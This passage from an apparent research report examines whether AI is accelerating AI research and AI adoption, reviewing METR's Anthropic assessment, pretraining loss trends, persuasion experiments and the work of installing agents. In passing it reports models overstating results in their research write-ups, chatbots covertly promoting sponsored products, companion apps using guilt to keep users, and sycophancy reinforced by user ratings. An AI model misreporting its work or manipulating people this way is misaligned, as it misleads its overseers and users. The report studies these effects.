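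TasteVal also gives the model its research problem. Choosing the problem is a different skill, and AI seems worse at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher and 50 percent for random guessing.

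Two other tests measured whether AI could produce new research results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. A discovery is a fair test of this kind only until it enters the training data.

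In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

Two questions and one training method are a small sample. The failures don't contradict TasteVal, which tests only how well a model designs and interprets experiments on a fixed problem. An AI system that is good at investigating a given problem can save a researcher a lot of time even if it can't replace them. The research loop can therefore speed up well before AI can run it alone, but overstated write-ups reduce the benefit because a person has to find the errors.

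### OpenAI's pretraining record

The pace of AI progress itself is stronger evidence, since it includes every bottleneck that a test of separate tasks leaves out. One way to measure it is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text one piece, or token, at a time. The loss is the average of how surprised the model is by each token that actually comes next:

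L = −(1/n) Σ ln P(token i | all earlier tokens).

The loss L, also called log-perplexity, would be zero for a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.7 (e^0.99) equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1 tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of 13 models on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki links a model at about 0.76 to OpenAI's first groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two joined straight lines to these data. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156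 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and training data, would suggest a slowdown instead.

AI research labour could explain this, but so could a backlog of human research being applied all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that the break coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years. If it then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated improvements together, loss would drop sharply even if people had done all the research at a steady pace. In that case, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. We think this explanation is at least as likely as a sudden sevenfold effect from AI labour.

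Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from RL, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this point about RL in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, for reasoning models with downloadable weights, ECI scores rise about half as fast as the overall trend even when the underlying model's loss stays the same.

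In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two indexes of capability stayed on theirs. A forecaster who multiplied expected capability gains by seven would be badly wrong. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they reason, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

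### The doubled pace at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop is running comes from inside one company, Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

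The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, which may be the better figure for forecasting adoption because customers can switch to whichever developer has the best model.

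METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. On a simple split, that is 0.72 of the additional 0.9, so Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

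Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR may still be right, but readers have to weigh its judgement against rival explanations without seeing what persuaded it.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, arguing that Anthropic may just have sped up later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no change that year, but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If each company's rate of improvement doubled once, a single cause that reached Anthropic a year later would explain both changes, and coding agents can hardly have been that cause in 2024. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced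 the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks that AI is the main reason the fast pace has continued.

The data are also consistent with a one-off jump. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable class of model than its earlier Opus line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, together with a slope only 1.63 times as steep as before, fits quite well. A jump alone is less plausible once unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone one could argue that the pace never changed apart from the jump, but that adding unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

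If AI did double the pace of capability growth, it must have much more than doubled researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through better software and more computing power. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

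Better software in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the software speedup. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for software, which gives 4 to 9 times for labour. Early, easy improvements also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra settles on roughly 10 times and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

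The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, given how badly programmers in METR's trial judged their own speed. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it isn't evidence that AI did. But software progress 2.5 times as fast would rule out an elasticity of substitution as low as 0.5, because at that value extra labour can at most double the speed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument have failed, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later.

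Even a tenfold rise in researchers' productivity may fall short of Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which is a 15 percent gain per ECI point. On the trend that dprkay reads from METR's graph, Anthropic gained about 29 points in the past year. If its researchers became ten times as productive over those 29 points, their productivity rose about 8 percent per point (10^(1/29) ≈ 1.08). To reach 15 percent per point, they would have had to become about 58 times as productive. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic's index may not match the ECI exactly and the threshold is very uncertain. But it suggests that research at Anthropic could speed up a lot without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining.

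### Telling the causes apart

AI labour, more computing power, a new training method and a backlog of human research can all make AI improve faster. Each should leave different evidence, which laboratories are well placed to look for.

| Cause | What we would expect to see | What a laboratory could publish |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | Little difference between old and new training recipes that use equal computing power | Training compute for each model, and tests of old recipes |
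| New training method | One lasting change of pace at each laboratory, soon after it adopts the method | When it first used the method at scale |
| Backlog of human research | A burst that fades | When researchers first tested the ideas behind each model |
| AI labour | Faster progress in teams that have stronger internal models | Results from giving teams access at different times |

The last of these would be the most convincing. When a laboratory finishes a new internal model, it could give a randomly chosen half of its research teams access two months early, then compare how much each group's findings improve a standard training run. Measuring improvements rather than timing tasks would avoid the problem with parallel agents that spoiled METR's trial. Teams share code, so those without the model would also benefit somewhat, and two months may be too short for the best ideas to pay off.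 Both problems would make AI's contribution look smaller than it is. A competitive laboratory might also refuse to hold back its best tool, but it could run the trial during the delay that often occurs while it checks that a model is safe for staff.

Routine figures would also help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 kinds of measurement, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how a company divides its computing power, and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than people. If AI is doing more of the research, people should spend less time writing code and more time checking it, and more computing power should go to running AI researchers. Data on how companies divide their computing power would also replace the guess behind Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates of how easily labour can substitute for chips. For commercially sensitive figures,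 Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry-wide totals.

A company's public summary can be too vague for forecasting. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate slightly under two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter to a forecaster, but a reader of the public report could have assumed a speed-up of only 1.3.

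Without better disclosure, outsiders will have to watch whether progress speeds up again. Another increase in pace in 2027, with no new training method and no faster growth in computing power, would be strong evidence that AI labour is speeding up research. A steady pace would be harder to interpret. A one-time change in training method would produce it, but so could AI labour if r is not above 1, because the extra work might only just keep up with the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

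## Testing whether AI persuades people to use more AI

A feedback loop through persuasion would run in ordinary conversations outside the laboratories. AI systems would recommend AI, people would follow the advice, use would rise, and the extra use would make later systems recommend AI more strongly. If any of these steps is weak, the loop's gain is small. If more use doesn't make later systems recommend AI more strongly, persuasion only increases p or q, and the baseline already includes most of that effect because chatbots have been giving advice for years.

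A chatbot can't directly persuade someone who never uses one. If N counts individuals, it can reach most non-users only through the people who already talk to it. This limit matters less if N counts firms, because a manager may use ChatGPT at home while the firm has no AI. Persuasion could also keep users from leaving or lead them to use AI for more hours, but the basic equation leaves out both effects.

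### Advice that favours AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models 100 questions about investments, fields of study, careers and business ideas. In a typical question, they asked for the top five investment sectors right now without mentioning AI. AI appeared in 75 percent of the models' lists and usually came first in those, with an average position of 1.2. Nearly every list of fields of study or business ideas included it, compared with 61 percent of career lists and 41 percent of investment lists.

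They call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such a list. An adviser in 2026 could reasonably think that AI is a promising subject to study. The wording of the questions may also have made AI appear more often. Every question asked for the best or most promising current options, and other research they cite finds that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

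Measuring bias requires a question with a known answer, so Trabelsi and colleagues took 2,004 job records from the US Department of Labor, half of them for AI jobs, and matched the two halves by year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated pay by 11 percent for the AI jobs and by 3.5 percent for the others. The researchers then swapped only the job titles in 495 matched pairs. The AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2 percent, but the AI jobs in those pairs actually paid 2.7 percent more. The predicted increase was therefore about 7 percent too high (1.102/1.027).

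The records used in this test give the prevailing wage, a standard rate for similar work in the area, which can differ from what the employer pays. If employers pay extra for AI skills, some of the apparent bias is accurate knowledge. A test on education avoids this problem by asking the models to estimate how many degrees and other credentials a college programme had awarded. Their estimates were 28 percent more inflated for AI programmes than for similar computing programmes, a gap that general enthusiasm for technology can't easily explain. All 11 models leaned towards AI in both tests.

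Even so, advising people to study AI or invest in it is different from advising them to use it. A student who follows a chatbot's suggestion to study machine learning joins the industry's workforce, and an investor who buys AI shares may help finance it. Neither is a new adopter, though both could eventually speed up diffusion by increasing supply.

A choice between a person and a machine is closer to an adoption decision. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) first asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms on 27 tasks. All eight rated the human experts higher on average. The researchers then showed each model ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, and asked it to bet on the better predictor. One predictor was right 90 percent of the time and the other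 50 percent. The algorithm was the more accurate predictor in half the trials, but the models bet on it 70 percent of the time when the task was predicting students' performance.

Those results date from 2024. When Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026, the newer models usually bet on the better predictor, and their remaining preference for algorithms was only borderline significant. Their trust ratings shifted towards algorithms, from clearly favouring people to roughly neutral. Both tendencies changed so much in a year and a half that forecasters can't safely extrapolate from either.

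Models also tend to prefer text written by models, according to a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues that Trabelsi and colleagues cite. This preference could increase AI adoption even if no one recommends using AI. If shoppers rely on chatbots, and chatbots favour AI-written product descriptions, sellers have a reason to use AI to write theirs.

Brand preferences matter less for total adoption because they affect which companies get users, not how many people use AI. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of one real and nine invented skincare brands, with identical products except for the name. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But the preference worked only as a tiebreaker. An invented brand won half the time once its rating was 0.075 stars higher, and a made-up clinical trial in its description was worth as much as 0.17 stars. *Auditing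 Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu et al., 2026) also found that GPT and Gemini favour American brands and destinations, while the Chinese model DeepSeek is more balanced. If the same habits extend to software, chatbots would steer customers towards the best-known AI companies.

### How strongly AI can persuade

Most experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told the model which side to argue for, then measured people's agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 afterwards and compared it with a control group's. The most effective instruction, to give a lot of information, moved opinions by 10.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual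 added less than half a point. Training the model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a later set of experiments in which AI competed with people in 18,978 conversations. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

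| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI systems' advantage came mostly from writing faster and at greater length. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, they only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as much as accurate ones.

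These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, around 40 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the contest with human persuaders, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14,779 people would sign real petitions using their own names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Giving information about the issue was the best way to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition.

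The results on behaviour probably carry over to adoption better than those on opinions. A person who thinks AI might be useful but has never tried it resembles a supporter who hasn't signed a petition. Trying a free chatbot takes about as much effort as signing, so an effect of several points on first use is plausible. Petition experiments provide little evidence about a firm that has to retrain its staff and rebuild its records, which is a much more expensive decision. Fading effects may matter less for adoption than for politics, because persuasion has to last only until people try the product and can judge it from their own experience.

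### Advice without an instruction to persuade

Researchers told the models in those experiments to persuade people, which normal chatbots aren't told to do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Some discussed the decision first with a chatbot, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants found the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant.

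The chatbot had adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the donations it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. This is a serious problem for predicting behaviour from the lists Trabelsi and colleagues collected, because their questions contained nothing about the user. A model that ranks AI first in answer to those questions may leave it out when advising someone who has just complained about computers.

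*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 percent later said they had followed its advice. The figure was 60 percent for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Some of these participants had probably planned to do the same thing anyway, especially if the chatbot agreed with them.

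An experiment that observes the decision before and after the advice avoids this problem. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio, received an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice. The typical person who revised moved about halfway to the recommendation. The quality of the reasons matters too. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. A chatbot that recommends AI to everyone, including firms with no use for it, would therefore lose some of its influence.

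### From recommendation to purchase

None of these experiments measures whether someone starts using AI. The closest evidence comes from a study of chatbots recommending other products. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked volunteers' web browsing to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a chatbot recommended a brand to people who had shown no recent interest in it, 5.5 percent visited the brand's website over the next week, compared with 3.1 percent in similar earlier periods. Searches for the brand rose by 4.3 percentage points. A passing mention had less than half the effect of a recommendation.

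Brands in the same category that the chatbot hadn't named gained almost nothing, so a general interest in shopping can't explain the result. But users might already have been thinking about the brand the chatbot named, and only a randomised experiment could rule that out. The data also don't include purchases. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which studies how AI affects shopping and so benefits if the effect is large.

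*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) did use random assignment. Its 2,012 participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one, barely above chance. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2 percent did. When the chat listed the sponsored books first without promoting them, 26.8 percent chose one, so the persuasion mattered much more than the chat format.

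Participants could then exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbot had changed which book people chose without making them want a book more. By analogy, a chatbot may be very good at persuading customers to switch AI products but much worse at persuading non-users to start using AI. The comparison is limited because everyone in the experiment already read e-books, but it is a reason not to treat the 61 percent as an adoption rate.

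### Flattery and attachment

Flattery could raise AI use by keeping existing users. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the flattering one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. These people tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also finds a clear preference for unconditional validation and warns that this preference may give developers a reason to keep the flattery.

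In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of the three chatbots or to none. People with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends or family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points narrower, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral chatbot. Because the researchers set the schedule of conversations, the result shows whom people wanted to ask for advice, not how much they would have used AI on their own.

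*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examines 1,200 goodbyes that users sent to six popular companion apps, whose chatbots play the part of a friend or partner. More than a third of the replies used emotional appeals to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or hints at something the user would miss. In controlled experiments, such replies produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye. But people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics made them more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others. The tactics therefore increase time spent on the app at first, but may later reduce the number of users and q.

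Some users also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. We can't tell from this episode how many users would have left otherwise. Attachment can also slow diffusion rather than speed it up, because users who refuse to give up an old model are slower to adopt its successor.

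### Whether distrust would stop it

So far, warning people that a chatbot is trying to sell them something seems to do little to stop it from persuading them. Salvi and colleagues told one group that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent without the warning and labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. Afterwards, the researchers told everyone which books the chatbot had promoted, and the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points.

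Distrust also depends on people noticing the persuasion. When the chatbot promoted books without a warning, only 22 percent of people reported any bias. That fell to 15 percent when the chatbot was instructed to hide what it was doing, although it was also less persuasive, with 40.7 percent choosing a sponsored book. Flattery may make persuasion even harder to notice. In the donation experiment, people who found their adviser more flattering also found it less manipulative, whether the adviser was a person or a chatbot.

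These experiments measure one person's reaction to one conversation. A newspaper report that a company had secretly trained its chatbot to promote its own products could reach millions of people and add to wider public opposition to AI. It would probably do more damage than you would expect from the 5 points.

### Whether more use makes AI more persuasive

Persuasion forms a loop only if more use makes AI better at recommending itself or more likely to do so. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. Using it to choose replies made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive. A company could plausibly use its customers' conversations the same way, to choose replies that keep people subscribed.

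Something similar has happened by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, another route, in which text written by AI enters the training data of later models and reinforces their preference for AI.

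However, a loop needs each additional user to help make the model more persuasive, and that seems unlikely here. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so 56,283 conversations are a tiny fraction of those it already has. Another hundred million users would add little to its ability to train a persuasive model. The limit is what the company chooses to do with its data. For example, OpenAI chose to reverse the effect when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. In the extended Bass equation, b, the progress that each additional user causes, is therefore close to zero for persuasion. Persuasion can still raise p or q, but its effect is more like that of an advertising campaign than a self-reinforcing process.

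### The size of the effect on p and q

The website visits that Iannelli and Ai measured are a starting point for estimating the effect. Suppose managers at firms without AI receive ten recommendations a year to try an AI product, and each raises the chance that they visit the seller's website by 2.4 percentage points. If one in 20 of these extra visits leads the firm to adopt AI, each recommendation raises the chance of adoption by 0.12 points, and ten raise it by 1.2 points, or 0.012.

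This number belongs in p if managers get the advice regardless of how many firms have adopted AI, and in q if they get it from people at firms that already have. The table adds it to the typical values, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38.

| Parameters | Years to 10% of M | Years to 50% of M | Years to 90% of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical values | 2.3 | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| 0.012 added to p | 1.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| 0.012 added to q | 2.2 | 6.4 | 11.5 |

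Persuasion by AI brings 90 percent adoption forward by about a year if it is added to p, and by about three months if it is added to q. The typical p of 0.03 covers all the advertising and publicity that an ordinary product gets, so adding 0.012 would be like increasing their effect by 40 percent. Once half the market has adopted, word of mouth adds 0.38 × 0.5, or 19 percentage points, to each remaining firm's yearly chance of adopting, about 16 times the 1.2 points that chatbots add.

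The estimate depends heavily on the share of visits that lead to adoption, which is a guess. If one extra visit in four led to adoption, p would rise to 0.09 and adoption would reach 90 percent after 8.2 years instead of 11.8. The number of recommendations is just as uncertain. Participants in the contest with human persuaders were paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few managers will spend that long letting a chatbot argue for AI. But a company that told its chatbot to promote AI could get a much larger effect per conversation, as the e-book experiment suggests.

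A chatbot company could measure the missing number, which is how much pro-AI bias adds to a firm's yearly chance of adopting AI. It could randomly give half of its users a model trained not to overrate AI, leave the other half with the current one, and count how many users' employers in each group buy an AI product for the first time over the next six months. The difference between the groups, converted to a yearly rate, would be that number. To separate p from q, the company could repeat the comparison in industries where few firms use AI and in industries where many do.

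## Testing whether agents can do the work of adoption

Once a manager has decided to buy AI, the firm still has to connect the system to its records, change how staff work and find the money. With earlier technologies, people did all of this, and it often took longer than developing the machine. AI agents that could do this work would shorten one of the slowest parts of diffusion. The electrification of American factories is the standard example of how slow this part can be.

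### Why the first electric motors changed so little

Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. Paul David reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried power to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity usually began by replacing the engine with a motor and keeping the shafts and belts. This saved a little money, but the machines still had to stand near the shaft, and the whole system turned even when only one was in use. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine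 without stopping the rest. Few owners would tear down a sound factory to get these benefits, so much of the change waited for new plants. David calculates that growth in the use of these motors accounts statistically for about half of the five-percentage-point acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth between the 1910s and the 1920s.

Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, gives a similar example from farming. A farmer in 1885 could have foreseen electric light in the kitchen and a faster trip to market, but the bigger gains came from tractors and electric water pumps, which needed new ploughs, larger farms, grain silos, mechanics and rural power grids. Bryan expects the same of agents. A worker can try a chatbot alone, but a firm that wants an agent to negotiate with its suppliers has to change its procedures and persuade the suppliers to deal with the agent.

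Productivity may appear to fall while firms make these changes. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper of that name. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Sales fall by 10 percent while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The new procedures and trained staff are valuable, but the accounts don't count them as output. When the ten employees return to their old jobs and the firm sells 20 percent more than it did at the start, measured productivity rises sharply. The figures then overstate the improvement because they leave out the earlier investment.

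A technology whose productivity gains follow a J-curve looks the same at first as a disappointing one, so weak productivity figures in 2026 are poor evidence either way. The comparison with electricity is also imperfect because electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them.

### The work of installing AI

An agent can do some of the redesigning. The table divides six common parts of an AI installation into work an agent can plausibly do today and decisions a firm normally reserves for someone with authority.

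| Task | Work an agent can do | Decision that needs authority |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting data | Write and test the connections | Who may see which records |
| Rewriting old software | Write and test the replacement | When to switch over, and who answers for a failure |
| Setting permissions | Draft the settings and look for gaps | What the agent may do without asking |
| Redesigning jobs | Map the current work and propose changes | Whose duties and targets change |
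| Training staff | Write guides and answer questions | How much paid time staff get to learn |
| Approving spending | Compare products and draft the case | Whether to sign |

Agents are already good at the first two kinds of work. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* gives a first-person account of using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build a personal tool after having stopped programming in early 2023. The tool draws on Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp, Google Drive and many other services, and most of the connections took one weekend. But all the accounts belonged to the person building the tool, who needed nobody's permission. An employee connecting the same services at a bank might also finish the code in a weekend, but then need three months to get the approvals.

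The right-hand column is also harder to automate than it looks. Bryan ranks five challenges in deploying an agent, from easiest to hardest. The firm has to explain the task and ensure that the agent really tries to do it. The agent then has to succeed when other people and other agents respond to it, get the information it needs from them, and have permission from partners, customers and regulators. Only the first two are mainly technical. For example, fearing a higher quota, a factory worker might not tell a purchasing agent how much a new component would speed up the work. A more capable agent would write better questions, but the worker would still have the same reason not to answer.

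### Whether slow uptake means missing ability

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Anthropic's Dario Amodei on this point, suggesting that "diffusion is cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He compared adopting AI with hiring people. An AI system can read a company's documents and messages in minutes, and copies of it can share what they learn. An employer who has tested one copy knows what the next will be like, whereas every new employee is a risk. Yet firms hire people all the time, and pay workers more than $50 trillion a year worldwide. If AI could do the same work, Patel argued, firms would find it easier to take on than a person.

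Amodei replies that even a product that is easy to use takes time to spread through a large company. A developer can start using Claude Code almost at once, but in a large firm lawyers have to review the contract, the security team has to approve the product, and somebody has to set it up for everyone. Senior managers have to understand why they should spend $50 million on it, then explain to the people below them how 3,000 developers will start using it. He reports that start-ups adopt such products many months before large firms in slower-moving industries do.

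Amodei's comparison between firms is a good one because both use the same product. If start-ups find it useful in January and a food distributor starts using it in September, the model's general ability can't explain the delay. The model might still be less able at the distributor's particular work, though. Large established firms tend to have a lot of old code, and there is some evidence that AI helps less with it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company for more than two years. Developers there who adopted AI produced 44 percent more in code projects begun since 2022, but in older projects the gain was 12 percent and not statistically significant.

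Patel's best evidence comes from his own business. He has tried for years to build AI tools for text-only tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He rates the results at about seven out of ten and still hires people, because he can't teach a model to improve over months as he can an employee. No legal department or purchasing committee is delaying him, so slow adoption in a business like his does suggest that the models lack a needed ability.

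Bryan's comparison with hiring is weaker. Employers can hire people easily partly because societies have spent a long time building arrangements such as employment contracts, references, professional licences and rules about who pays for an employee's mistakes. He notes that the equivalents for agents barely exist. It isn't clear, for instance, how a supplier should check that an agent represents the firm it claims to, or whether a manager should be liable for a 20,000-page contract that only agents can read.

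Amodei also concedes that one obstacle to deployment is unreliable computer use, meaning that models can't yet dependably operate ordinary programs on a screen. He adds that many companies find Claude Code so productive that they shortcut their usual purchasing process, which they did less for Anthropic's earlier products. If so, the length of the delay depends partly on ability, because managers push for faster legal review when they badly want a product. Limited ability and slow purchasing procedures can both delay adoption in the same firm, and better models should reduce the delay without removing it.

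The company that He and colleagues studied is a useful test because it had already removed most of the obstacles Amodei lists. It paid for AI tools without limiting users or spending, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. Output barely changed when the goal was announced. It rose by about 12 percent when each developer began using AI, grew as the developer used it more, and reached double the old level only after ten months, a delay that approvals can't explain.

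This might be because people learned to use the tools or because the tools improved. The researchers found no extra gain for AI users after the release of any of three new models, which favours the first explanation. But few developers were still working without AI by then, so the comparison was imprecise. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gains were steady or falling for months, then rose sharply around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early users of an older code-completion tool, whose underlying model did not change, showed no such rise. We think this study is better evidence, and it supports Patel's view that the models' limited ability was holding back the benefits, at least in programming.

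### From pilots to production

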